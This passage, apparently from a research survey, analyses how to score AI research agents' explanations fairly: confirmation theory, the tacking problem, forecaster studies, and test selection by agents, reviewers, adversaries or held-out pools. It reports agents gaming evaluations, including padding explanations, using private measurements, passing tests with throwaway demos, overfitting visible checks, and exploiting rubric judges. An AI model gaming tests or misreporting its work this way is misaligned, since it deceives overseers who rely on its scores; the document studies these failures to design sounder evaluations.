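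Some explanations can't be told apart however many items the program draws. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, scores models on held-out experiments and doesn't require them to match the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can make similar predictions. In one of his examples, the rate of a chemical reaction depends only on the amount of enzyme and the concentration of one substance. A competing system proposed a formula that also included small effects from temperature, acidity and three other substances. Its error was 0.018, below the limit of 0.05, so it passed. Anyone who took the formula as an explanation would wrongly believe that these additional factors affect the rate.

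A new field may have no pool of experiments to draw from. For language models, people can build one within days, at one or two dollars per investigation. In other fields they can simulate experiments, as MechHypoBench and *SciGame* do, but a simulation contains only the mechanisms its designers put in. Otherwise, like CASP's organisers, they have to find laboratories that are about to measure something for their own reasons and will keep the result private until the predictions are in.

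## When a correct prediction counts in favour of the explanation

A correct prediction may not be enough reason to reward the explanation, whoever chose the test. The agent may have got the prediction from somewhere else, or the explanation may not imply it.

### Relevance, surprise and source

The argument from "the prediction came true" to "the explanation is good" needs three premises:

1. Relevance: the prediction follows from the explanation.
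2. Surprise: the prediction was unlikely without the explanation.
3. Source: no other knowledge produced the prediction.

The opinion-tracking explanation of flattery supplies a counterexample to each.

To see why relevance matters, suppose the agent predicts that the model will reassure people who ask for advice far more often than a human would, and this comes true when many forecasters would not have expected it. Someone who only asks for advice has stated no opinion for the model to track, so the explanation implies the opposite prediction, Advice. The agent would earn a reward for a result that counts against its explanation. POPPER's relevance checker is meant to catch such mismatches.

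The "wrong opinion" prediction follows from the explanation but isn't surprising, since a forecaster would give it a probability of about 97% without the explanation. Training can also change how surprising a prediction is. When Pres and colleagues trained a model to follow its own stated rules, the accuracy of a predictor that had not read the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, so there was less left for the rules to explain.

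Even when a test is relevant to the explanation and its result is surprising, the agent may already know the result. Suppose a reader of the explanation gives the correct result a probability of 0.7, and a sceptical forecaster without the explanation gives it 0.2. If the agent has privately run the test, it can announce 0.98 and score ln(0.98/0.2) = 1.59 nats, although the explanation justifies only ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25. The other 0.34 comes from the private measurement. A vaguer explanation, such as "the model responds to what the user has said", might raise a reader's forecast only from 0.2 to 0.3, which would justify 0.41 nats, but the agent would still score 1.59.

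Philosophers have a formal version of the first two premises. *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation* (Sprenger, 2011) defines evidence E as confirming a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if H and K are consistent and together entail E, but K alone does not. The entailment is an exact form of relevance, and the condition on K is an all-or-nothing form of surprise. The definition has no counterpart to source, because it is about statements and not about how anyone came to make them.

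An explanation often implies a prediction only when combined with background knowledge. In Sprenger's example, the hypothesis that light behaves like a wave implies a striped pattern on a screen only if we also assume that the light passes through two slits and that waves interfere. Similarly, opinion tracking implies Hidden answer only if the notice about who will see the reply doesn't change the model's behaviour in some other way. A proposer whose prediction fails can blame such an assumption, so it should have to state its assumptions when it commits to the prediction.

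Sometimes the agent uses a measurement to fill in a number that its explanation left open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher John Worrall treats such cases. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the interference stripes, but the stripes support that wavelength only if there are independent reasons to believe the wave theory. Similarly, an agent could measure that a stated opinion wins 64% of the time, write that number into its explanation, and predict 64% for the next batch. Success would support the number but provide little evidence about whether the model tracks opinions. If the same number also predicted the result of a different kind of test, that would support both the number and the explanation.

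### An idle claim shares the credit

Even when a prediction follows from an explanation, it may follow from only part of it. *The Paradoxes of Confirmation* (Sprenger, 2020) gives a standard example. General relativity implies that the Sun bends starlight. So does the claim that general relativity is true and the moon consists of green cheese, because adding a premise never invalidates a deduction. If the eclipse observations of 1919 confirm every claim that entails them, they also confirm this combined claim.

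This is the tacking problem, which Carl Hempel's work anticipated in the 1940s. Clark Glymour later made it part of his case against the deductive account of confirmation. According to Waters's *Relevance Logic Brings Hope to Hypothetico-Deductivism*, Glymour objected that formal versions of the account don't ensure that evidence is relevant to the theory it confirms.

An agent's irrelevant addition would sound more sensible than green cheese. The agent might write that the model tracks stated opinions "and acquired this habit in the last weeks of training". The added claim makes no difference to whether Hidden answer comes true.

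Bayesians reply that the evidence supports the longer explanation less than the shorter one. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, prove that this depends on how we measure support. Suppose opinion tracking has a probability of 0.4, and the claim about the last weeks of training has an independent probability of 0.25. Hidden answer has a 0.7 chance if the model tracks opinions and 0.2 if it doesn't, which makes 0.4 overall. Then Hidden answer comes true. (These numbers are invented.)

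| | Opinion tracking alone | With the idle claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the test | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Difference, after minus before | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Likelihood ratio, P(E given H) / P(E given not H) | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Ratio, after divided by before | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The idle claim reduces support on the difference and likelihood-ratio measures but not on the ratio measure. This is awkward for anyone using the logarithmic score with a baseline, because that score is the logarithm of the ratio measure. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio measure equals P(E given H)/P(E), the explanation's forecast p divided by the baseline b. The agent therefore scores ln 1.75 = 0.56 nats with or without the idle claim.

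Switching to the difference measure means that an agent that expects to fail could reduce its loss by padding its explanation with an idle claim. *Irrelevant Conjunction* extends the paradox to evidence that counts against a hypothesis. If Hidden answer fails, the probability of opinion tracking falls from 0.40 to 0.20, a loss of 0.20. The probability of opinion tracking and the idle claim together falls from 0.10 to 0.05, a loss of 0.05.

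In *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013), Mayo agrees with Glymour that the Bayesian reply scarcely solves the real problem. *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* adds that showing that the support is smaller only softens the conflict with intuition. The problem for training is that a single score for the whole explanation doesn't show which parts earned it. In the example, the probability of the claim about the last weeks of training stays at 0.25 after the test.

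An agent could exploit this by attaching a different idle claim to each of ten copies of one sound explanation and submitting them as ten explanations. Each would score 0.56 nats, for a total of 5.6. If a judge also rewards depth or novelty, the agent could add impressive but untested claims, which would seem more credible because the predictions succeeded.

In an arbitrary conjunction, establishing one claim gives no reason to believe the others. The philosopher Marc Lange changed Maher's coin-flip example so that the first 99 flips alternate between heads and tails. We then trust the person who watched those flips about as much on flip 100 as the person who predicted them, because an obvious pattern connects the flips. Likewise, success on Hidden answer should make us more confident about an agent's other claims only if something in the explanation connects them.

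### Deleting one sentence at a time

Logicians have tried to define idle parts exactly. Sprenger describes Gerhard Schurz's proposal that part of an inference is irrelevant if replacing it with anything at all would leave the inference valid. This definition handles the standard tacking cases, but rewriting a statement in a logically equivalent form can change which parts count as irrelevant.

Explanations in ordinary language allow a cruder test. An interpreter forecasts each result from the full explanation, then again with one sentence missing. The drop in score shows how much that sentence contributed. Suppose Hidden answer and Removed heads both came true, and the interpreter gave them these (invented) probabilities:

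| What the interpreter read | Hidden answer | Removed heads | Total loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |
| Without "the model tracks stated opinions" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.32 nats |
| Without "a few attention heads carry the opinion" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.69 nats |
| Without "it acquired this habit in the last weeks of training" | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

The sentence about training gets no credit. Without such sentences, the ten padded explanations are the same, so the agent should get credit only once.

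That sentence could still be true and useful. It implies that versions of the model saved earlier in training flatter less, which could be tested. The trainer should withhold the reward for the sentence until it passes such a test, but has no reason to punish the agent for including it.

Deletion can also make a useful sentence look unnecessary. If the explanation describes opinion tracking twice in different words, removing either sentence alone doesn't change the prediction, so the interpreter has to try removing both together.

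Replacing part of an explanation can show that the part is irrelevant when deleting it does not. Suppose the agent that privately measured the gardening effect writes, "If the model tracks opinions, it will flatter more about gardening." The gardening result follows from this explanation. But if we replace "tracks opinions" with "seeks approval" throughout, the prediction stays the same, so it did not depend on opinion tracking.

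Glymour used a similar move to argue that the deductive account was hopeless. In ordinary logic, any true observation E makes "if H, then E" true, whatever H is. If that conditional is added to the background knowledge, H entails E, so E confirms H on the deductive account. Sprenger answers that this counts the observation twice, first to obtain the conditional and then as evidence for H. The agent's gardening sentence involves the same double counting.

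### Forecasts with a matching or borrowed explanation

Ning and colleagues compared forecasts made with an agent's explanation, without it, and with a replacement for it. Each of their 336 cases ("states") has a machine-learning model, some measurements of it, and a planned change to how it works or learns. An agent explains what the change should do, and a forecaster then predicts how much the model's performance on held-out data will change.

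The forecaster makes two separate predictions in each of three conditions: with no explanation, with the matching explanation, and with a donor explanation, which the agent wrote for another case. If the predictions are better with the matching explanation than in either of the other conditions, the improvement came from that explanation's information about this case and not merely from having an explanation to read.

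In one case, the planned change was to describe molecules by larger fragments when predicting their biological activity. The matching explanation predicted that performance would drop by 0.010, because different fragments would end up sharing a code. The donor explanation predicted a rise of 0.012. Performance fell by 0.020. The forecaster's average prediction was −0.003 with no explanation, −0.013 with the matching one and +0.001 with the donor. The matching explanation therefore moved the forecast closer to the actual result, as a useful explanation should.

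Across all the cases, this pattern disappeared. The table gives the average forecasting error, for which lower is better.

| Setting | Cases | No explanation | Matching | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks (percentage points of accuracy) | 120 | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| Tox21, activity of molecules (ROC AUC, a ranking score) | 72 | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| OpenML, 24 varied prediction tasks (skill score) | 144 | 0.0843 | 0.0917 | 0.0844 |

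The matching explanation gave no statistically confirmed gain in accuracy over no explanation in any setting. On a second measure in the synthetic tasks, log loss, its error was lower than the donor's (0.191 against 0.241). But the donors there described a different change to the model, so they may have misled the forecaster. Matching explanations also doubled the width of the forecaster's 80% ranges for accuracy, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, while the share of outcomes inside them rose only from 59% to 61%.

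In half the synthetic cases, Ning and colleagues asked the agent for a prediction card with six fields: the direction of the effect, its size, an intermediate sign to look for, the conditions in which the change should help, a result that would refute the explanation, and what would happen under a different change. The number of complete cards rose from 0 of 60 to 59 of 60, but the predicted directions were no more accurate (57.6% with cards, 59.6% with ordinary proposals).

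Of the 111 directions the agents predicted, 109 were improvements. The agents were right 58.6% of the time, and always predicting an improvement would have been right 57.7% of the time. Cards are useful for holding an agent to definite predictions, but they didn't make its predictions better.

On Tox21, matching cards reduced the gap between two forecasts of the same case by 64.5%, from 0.0100 to 0.0036, but barely changed the error. Donor cards reduced the gap by 59.1%. Both kinds of card contain numerical predictions, and the forecaster probably stayed close to those numbers whether or not they were right. Agreement between forecasts is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is good.

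Ning and colleagues then separated the numerical predictions in the Tox21 cards from the description of the mechanism, removed any sentence that directly forecast the result, and swapped in the donor's numbers or mechanism. With the original numbers, the donor's mechanism gave an error 0.0005 lower than the real mechanism did, a difference well within chance. All seven versions of the card gave slightly larger errors than no card.

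### What the null result leaves open

The mechanism that Ning and colleagues wrote as a control was unusually informative. It concerned 20 pairs of artificial tasks, each pair containing one task with a linear relationship to learn and one with a nonlinear relationship. The planned change, letting the model use squared terms, raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on the nonlinear tasks and lowered it by 1.1 on the linear ones. A note correctly stating the type of relationship cut the forecasting error from 6.39 to 3.80 points, the 2.60-point gain mentioned at the start. A false note raised the error to 8.15 points.

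The true note was almost enough on its own to predict the outcome, so the forecaster might still miss a subtler clue. Outcomes in the main study were much harder to predict. On OpenML, always predicting no change would have done about as well as the forecaster did without an explanation. A forecaster that can barely predict the results may also be unable to use a good explanation of them.

DeepSeek V4 models wrote the explanations and also made the forecasts. If the explanations contained only what the forecaster would have inferred without them, they couldn't improve its predictions, but a reader with different knowledge might still have learned something. Hong and Roth's finding that weaker readers gained more from explanations makes this plausible.

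The donors on Tox21 and OpenML were also very similar to the cases they were compared with. Each came from the same task with the same planned change and differed only in the random seed. The change had an effect in the same direction for both seeds in 27 of 36 pairs on Tox21 and 54 of 72 on OpenML. A true account of why the change works should usually apply to both seeds, so failing to beat this donor is only weak evidence against an explanation. It shows only that the explanation had no detectable value specific to one seed.

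Similar donors can't explain why the matching explanations failed to beat no explanation, and technical failures can't fully explain it either. The software that extracted the agents' claims left 78 of the 144 OpenML cards empty, but when the researchers gave a cheaper DeepSeek model the agents' full notes instead, the error was 0.0831, compared with 0.0826 without notes.

The confidence intervals include modest gains, with upper ends corresponding to a reduction in error of about 15% on Tox21, 8% for accuracy on the synthetic tasks and 3% on OpenML. So these explanations probably didn't make this forecaster much more accurate on those measures, but the study is much weaker evidence about explanations from stronger agents or experiments outside machine learning.

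Explanations have helped forecasters elsewhere. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features. The score was

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

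which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removed. It ranged from 11% to 37%.

Their donors were also better suited to the research question. Each donor explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer to the same question, so it was a plausible account of the right decision. The models' own explanations removed 30 to 36% of the errors, and the donor explanations removed 28 to 33%. The advantage was consistent, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. But about nine tenths of the benefit came from content that another model could have written without access to the model it was explaining.

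These models were describing their own decisions, while Ning and colleagues' agents were guessing what would happen in an outside experiment. That may be why explanations helped in one study and not the other, although the tasks and forecasters differed too.

### Should the proposer or an outsider derive the predictions?

The proposer can usually work out what follows from its explanation better than an outside interpreter, who has only the text. This was also an argument for letting the proposer choose its own tests. But the proposer can use knowledge it never wrote down, and nobody can tell from the probability it announces whether it has done so.

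Comparing the two forecasts shows how much is at stake. If the proposer announces p, the interpreter derives q from the text, and the baseline is b, then for a prediction that comes true

ln(p/b) = ln(q/b) + ln(p/q)

ln(q/b) is the credit for the written explanation, and ln(p/q) is what the proposer added. Suppose the proposer gives Removed heads a probability of 0.9, the interpreter gives it 0.5 because the text doesn't specify which heads to disable, and the baseline is 0.4. The proposer's gain of 0.81 nats splits into 0.22 for the explanation and 0.59 for everything else. The formula can't distinguish whether that 0.59 came from a private trial or from a legitimate deduction that the interpreter missed.

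Rewarding only ln(q/b) keeps the proposer's unwritten knowledge out of the score, but the reward then depends on how well the interpreter reads the explanation. MechHypoBench's interpreter got 12 to 17% of comparisons wrong even when it had a correct explanation in words.

Often the text doesn't make clear whether the prediction follows from the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues studied a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. For edits that changed the model's behaviour, the tool's output almost always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. When the output doesn't state the connection, an interpreter has to guess it, and a lucky guess doesn't count in favour of the explanation.

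Using several interpreters can help to show why a prediction was wrong. If only one goes wrong, it probably misread the text, but if they all make the same wrong prediction, the explanation is more likely to be at fault. Mayne and colleagues found that 5 to 15% of explanations misled all five interpreters. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, so a reader who understood the stated principle perfectly would have made the wrong prediction.

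An outside interpreter also has knowledge of its own. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models had to predict how a text classifier would label new examples, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. Someone who always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the models scored over 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the categories. In one comparison, the average score was 71.2% whether the explanation associated dentists with "teeth" and "dentistry" or merely listed "professor" and "faculty" as signs that someone wasn't a dentist.

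Subtracting the score the same interpreter gets without the explanation removes most of this unearned credit. Hiding the category names is meant to stop the interpreter from relying on what it knows about dentists, but the best-scoring "explanation" then simply revealed which anonymous label stood for which category. An agent trained on an interpreter's forecasts could similarly learn to write the expected results into its explanation, so someone should remove those sentences before the interpreter reads it, as Ning and colleagues did with their cards.

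The proposer can still use its expertise by writing out how each consequence follows from the explanation, including the assumptions and, for Removed heads, the names of the heads. The interpreter then checks each step and gives its own probability, which determines the reward. If naming the heads raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the proposer has earned the increase by writing down something that others can use. If the proposer thinks the interpreter has misread the explanation, it should be able to object and have a second interpreter decide. It must object before anyone sees the outcome, because afterwards it would object only to the readings that lowered its score.

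## Comparing and combining the ways of choosing

When people can afford to test only a few of an explanation's consequences, how much the results reveal depends on who chose the tests.

### Two explanations and five tests

Suppose explanations A and B each have 20 consequences, of which 18 are true for A and 12 for B. There is money to test five consequences per explanation.

If the agent picks the tests and already knows the outcomes, both explanations pass all five. If a program draws the tests at random, A passes 4.5 on average and B passes 3. The probability that A passes all five is

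(18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 0.55

and for B it is 0.05. A perfect adversary, which recognises every false consequence, tests those first. A has only two, so it passes the other three tests. B has eight, so it fails all five.

| Who chooses | A passes, on average | B passes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, knowing the outcomes | 5 | 5 |
| A random draw | 4.5 | 3 |
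| An adversary that recognises half of the false consequences | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| A perfect adversary | 3 | 0 |

A reviewer who can't tell which consequences are false does about as well as the random draw. A better-informed reviewer does better than the draw but not as well as the perfect adversary.

The random draw ranks A above B 81% of the time, ties them 15% of the time and ranks B above A 4% of the time. The perfect adversary always ranks them correctly and finds both of A's faults, but its scores can't be used as estimates of accuracy. A's score of 3 out of 5 suggests that 60% of its consequences are true, when 90% are. B also averages 3 under random draws, so a score of 3 means little unless we know who chose the tests. The perfect adversary also gives 0 to every explanation with five or more false consequences, so it can't distinguish B from an explanation that is wrong about everything.

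Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on trained models in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, which compared 15 ways of choosing which inputs to check. One model classified film reviews with 87.5% accuracy. With an average of 125 reviews to check, random selection found 21 errors and gave an estimate of the model's accuracy that was off by 2.6 percentage points. A method that selects inputs unlike the training data found 123 errors, but its estimate was off by 83 points.

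Finding more errors didn't always mean finding more kinds of error. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the errors by likely cause, the 123 from the error-seeking method fell into two groups, while the 21 from the random draw fell into four. On one model that reads handwritten digits, though, the same method found both more errors and more groups than the random draw.

### Weak adversaries, padded lists and expensive tests

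An imperfect adversary can still be useful. The one in the third row of the table recognises each false consequence half the time, tests those it recognises first and fills any remaining places at random. It separates A from B almost as well as the perfect adversary does. However, the same adversary has to attack both explanations. If a perfect adversary attacks A and one that is no better than chance attacks B, both explanations average 3 and look equally good.

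The tests can also be wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four language models wrote tests for a program after reading only its specification. The tests passed a correct program written by people 30 to 56% of the time and failed 13 to 84% of the wrong programs. Tests by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught the smallest share of wrong programs. They passed the correct program 56% of the time and the model's own wrong programs 87% of the time, perhaps because the tests and the programs shared a misreading of the specification. The 87% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven software projects.

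Errors like these bring the scores of A and B closer together. Suppose a test fails a true consequence 40% of the time and passes a false one 20% of the time. Under random draws, A then passes 2.8 tests on average and B passes 2.2, so the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.6.

Padding the list has a similar effect. If the agent adds ten trivial consequences to each explanation, A has 28 true consequences out of 30 and B has 22. With a random draw, A now passes an average of 4.7 of the five tests and B passes 3.7, and B's chance of passing all five rises from 5% to 18%. Padding doesn't change the results against the perfect adversary, where A still passes three tests and B passes none. Scoring against a baseline would remove the credit for the trivial consequences, but on average a third of the randomly drawn tests would still go to them.

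Tests also differ in price. Suppose 15 of A's consequences cost $1 each to test, the other five cost $10 each, and both of its false consequences are among those five. This is realistic, because an agent can run the cheap tests itself and repair its explanation before submitting it. A selector who wants to run as many tests as possible for $15 runs all the cheap ones, and A passes all 15.

The same $15 also buys five cheap tests and one expensive one, drawn at random within each price group. The cheap results count for 15/20 of the estimate and the expensive result for 5/20. A's estimated accuracy is 100% if the expensive test passes, which happens three times in five, and 75% if it fails. The estimate averages 90%, which is A's true accuracy, but a single result can move it by 25 points.

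### Who pays, and for what

Each way of choosing has its own main cost and its own weakness.

| Who chooses | Main cost | What the agent can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Complete records of its experiments, and a strong baseline | Results it measured privately |
| A reviewer | Expert time for every explanation | The reviewer's favourite questions |
| An adversarial model | A second model, and reruns of the failures it reports | Weaknesses that both models overlook |
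| A held-out pool | Building the pool, and replacing items that leak | Regularities in the pool |

The cost of human review grows with the number of explanations, whereas one pool of prompt edits can be used for all of them. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues report, a pool of 1,000 edits would cost at least $250 to $500. If a reviewer costs $50 per explanation (an invented figure), reviewing ten explanations would cost $500, and reviewing the 100,000 explanations scored in a training run would cost $5 million. Human review is practical for a few important explanations or for spot checks, but not for scoring every attempt in training.

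### Changing only the choice of evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of how the same agent's explanations score on tests chosen by an agent, by a reviewer, by an adversary and from a held-out pool. Independent audits of whether an agent's comparisons are confounded would be simpler, but they are also close to absent, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists.

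*The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers simulated physical processes, such as a substance that drifts and spreads, and used a program called the verifier to check whether any of 92 candidate equations fitted the data. The verifier received only a numerical summary of each simulation, chosen from twelve permitted summaries, some too coarse to capture the process. The researchers varied only how the summary was chosen. The correct equation was among the candidates in 1,500 of the 1,800 cases.

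| Rule for choosing the summary | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the one with the highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Always take the same fine-grained one | 1,442 | 41 | 317 |
| Require four summaries to agree | 1,435 | 3 | 362 |

The score rewarded decisive verdicts, and it could reward a rejection more than an identification. As a result, the highest-scoring summary always led the verifier to report that no candidate fitted. The best retuning of the score cut the errors to 13 in 180, so much of this failure was due to that particular score. Requiring agreement isn't always worth the lost verdicts. On a second set of 900 cases, the fixed summary was right every time, while the agreement rule gave no verdict in 255.

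Oikonomou and Raonic also asked Claude models to choose the summary. Claude Opus 4.8's choices led to 2 wrong verdicts in 180 cases when they told it to be accurate, and 174 when they told it to maximise the score, which it had not been trained on. In separate prompts, it named one coarse summary as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases, yet it chose that summary in 175 of those 188 when told to report missing physics. The model could evidently recognise bad evidence, but its choice depended on the goal it was given.

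*MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) compared rules for choosing experiments while keeping the possible mechanisms and tests the same. A classifier learned to read handwritten digits from images that also contained two planted shortcuts. The selector had to identify which of six mechanisms the classifier used, through tests that flipped, scrambled or removed parts of the images. Each rule was scored by how often the selector identified the mechanism, averaged over budgets of zero to four tests.

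A rule that chose the most informative test scored 0.91, and random choice scored about 0.87. A rule that chose the test on which the classifier should do best scored 0.78, worse than random choice, although it had the same information as the first rule. This was a small, artificial problem with a complete list of mechanisms, which real research rarely has.

### Nominations and split budgets

One way to combine selectors is to have the agent nominate consequences and a verifier draw the tests from that list at random. This uses the agent's knowledge of its own explanation, but the list has to be long. If it has only ten entries, an agent that knows the outcomes can nominate ten true consequences for either explanation and pass every test. If the agent has to nominate 15, A still passes every test, but B's list must include three false consequences, so B passes four of the five tests on average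 and all five 26% of the time. If the list includes all 20, this is the same as an ordinary random draw. The verifier also has to remove trivial consequences before drawing.

Another option is to divide the budget, for example by drawing three of the five tests at random and having a perfect adversary independently choose the other two. On average, A passes 2.7 of the random tests and B passes 1.8. Both fail the adversary's two tests. The adversary has found everything wrong with A, which is useful for repairing it, but two tests are too few to show that B is worse.

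The two results should be reported separately. Pooling them would give A an average of 2.7 out of 5, or 54%, which would badly understate its accuracy and hide that all the certain failures came from the adversary.

A single set of tests can sometimes be used both to estimate accuracy and to find errors early. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tried 13 selection strategies on 17 models that classify computer code. Earlier studies had often found a conflict between the two goals, but in this study, strategies based on statistical sampling did not systematically trade one goal for the other. Such strategies can test suspicious items more often and then reweight the results, as in the example with expensive tests.

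### Declaring the scope in advance

An agent can also state beforehand which consequences its explanation covers. It could then include only those it is sure of, so the scoring needs to penalize narrow coverage.

Suppose the tests come from all 20 consequences. The agent earns 1 point for a correct prediction, loses 1 for a wrong one and scores 0 when its explanation makes no prediction. The table gives the expected total for five tests.

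| Explanation | Predicts all 20 consequences | Covers only its true consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 3.0 |

B's agent raises its score by admitting where its explanation fails, but it can't reach A's score because it gets no points for eight of the 20 consequences. An explanation that covered a single true consequence would score only 0.25.

Some tests should still fall outside the declared scope, because tests inside it can't show that the scope is too narrow. The psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and proposes only triples like 8, 10, 12 will always hear "yes", although the rule is any increasing sequence. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) builds similar games for language models, in which only a triple that breaks the player's suspected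 rule can reveal that the real rule is broader.

Likewise, suppose an agent says that a model tracks opinions stated in English. This explanation might pass every test in English, and only a test in another language could show that the restriction to English was unnecessary.

### Steering with one signal, certifying with another

The tests described so far only produce a score, but an agent also needs results to guide its research. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, propose using separate evidence for scoring and guidance. They take the idea from fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer looks for bugs in another program by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs. Few inputs cause a crash, so the fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches and concentrates on inputs that reach something new. This coverage record guides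 the search, but only a separate check, such as detecting a crash, counts as finding a bug.

In their proposal, a research agent would similarly steer by a cheap measure of progress, such as whether an experiment ruled out an explanation. Protected tests, which the agent can't use to guide its search, would decide whether it had discovered anything. They make three predictions:

- A good progress signal will predict which findings pass the protected tests.
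- Agents that steer by such a signal will make more confirmed discoveries for the same money than agents that sample repeatedly.
- Protected tests will produce fewer false discoveries than reporting the steering score.

They propose experiments to check these predictions but haven't run them. Their evidence is one example from DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of simulated worlds with hidden laws, in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. In one run, they showed the agent after each experiment how badly its current law fitted its data and which conditions it had already explored. The agent realised that the particles might differ, and its explanation scored 1.0. In a run without this information, the explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. The comparison suggests that better steering can help, though it has only two runs. It doesn't test the prediction about false discoveries,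 because both explanations were scored on the benchmark's protected tests.

B shows why that prediction is plausible. Suppose the agent tests five of B's consequences at random during its research. On average two fail, and the agent adds exceptions to its explanation that fix only those two results. If the same five tests are then used to certify the explanation, it scores 5 out of 5. On five new tests from the other 15 consequences, it would still average 3, because the exceptions don't apply to them. If the agent had instead found the real cause of the failures, its score on the new tests would improve too.

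*cua-speedrun* (2026) includes a real case of this. A coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could see its prediction error on six models but not on a seventh. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was solved, but the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

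Agents also overlook faults without any such pressure. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find components inside a language model that respond to particular concepts, using test sentences the agents wrote themselves. Some agents chose a component for Portuguese that responded to an English warranty statement but not to an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain from the hidden tests. In *FeatureArc*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), ten coding agents extended a piece of software in stages without learning the results of hidden tests. In 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

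It is less certain how much the separation itself helps. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that enters machine-learning competitions. The agent reached an average percentile rank of 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 when it measured its own progress, compared with 71.8 and 76.0 when an outside program measured its progress on fixed, hidden data. The researchers also set aside untouched data for choosing the final entry, but the data that had steered the search worked almost as well.

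Most of the benefit therefore came from consistent outside measurement rather than a second set of data. The coding agent in *cua-speedrun* may have overfitted so badly because it had results from only six models. Separate tests probably matter most when the evidence guiding the search is scarce or the search is long.

### What repeated training changes

An agent trained repeatedly can learn any selector's habits, not just a reviewer's favourite questions. If a selector always tests the same five kinds of consequence, training favours explanations that get those five right, even if they get the other 15 wrong. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents with access to the tests passed them using a throwaway demonstration, while the software library they were supposed to build was unused or missing.

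Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed this process during training. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a cheap language model judging each answer against a fixed list of criteria. A stronger judge, which was not used in training, graded the models on separate questions. For the main medical model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

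The remedy was to leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step. For the largest science model, leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. A random draw hides which criteria will count next, but the full list stays the same, so the model can still learn to exploit it.

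They also found that leaving out similar criteria together worked better than leaving them out separately, because a near-copy of a missing criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. A selector should likewise treat near-identical consequences as one. In their experiments, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones scored worse than ordinary training. Concentrating on the most revealing tests might also hurt, although the weighting rule was a fixed formula and an adversary that learns might do better.

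Drawing new tests each time also makes the scores noisier. In one example from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), five random draws from the same collection of texts led to similar explanations of one component of a language model, but one measure of how well they predicted its activity ranged from −0.316 to 0.707. Yang and colleagues limited this problem by scoring all of a model's answers to the same question on the same randomly chosen criteria. Competing explanations can share a draw only if their tests come from a common pool.
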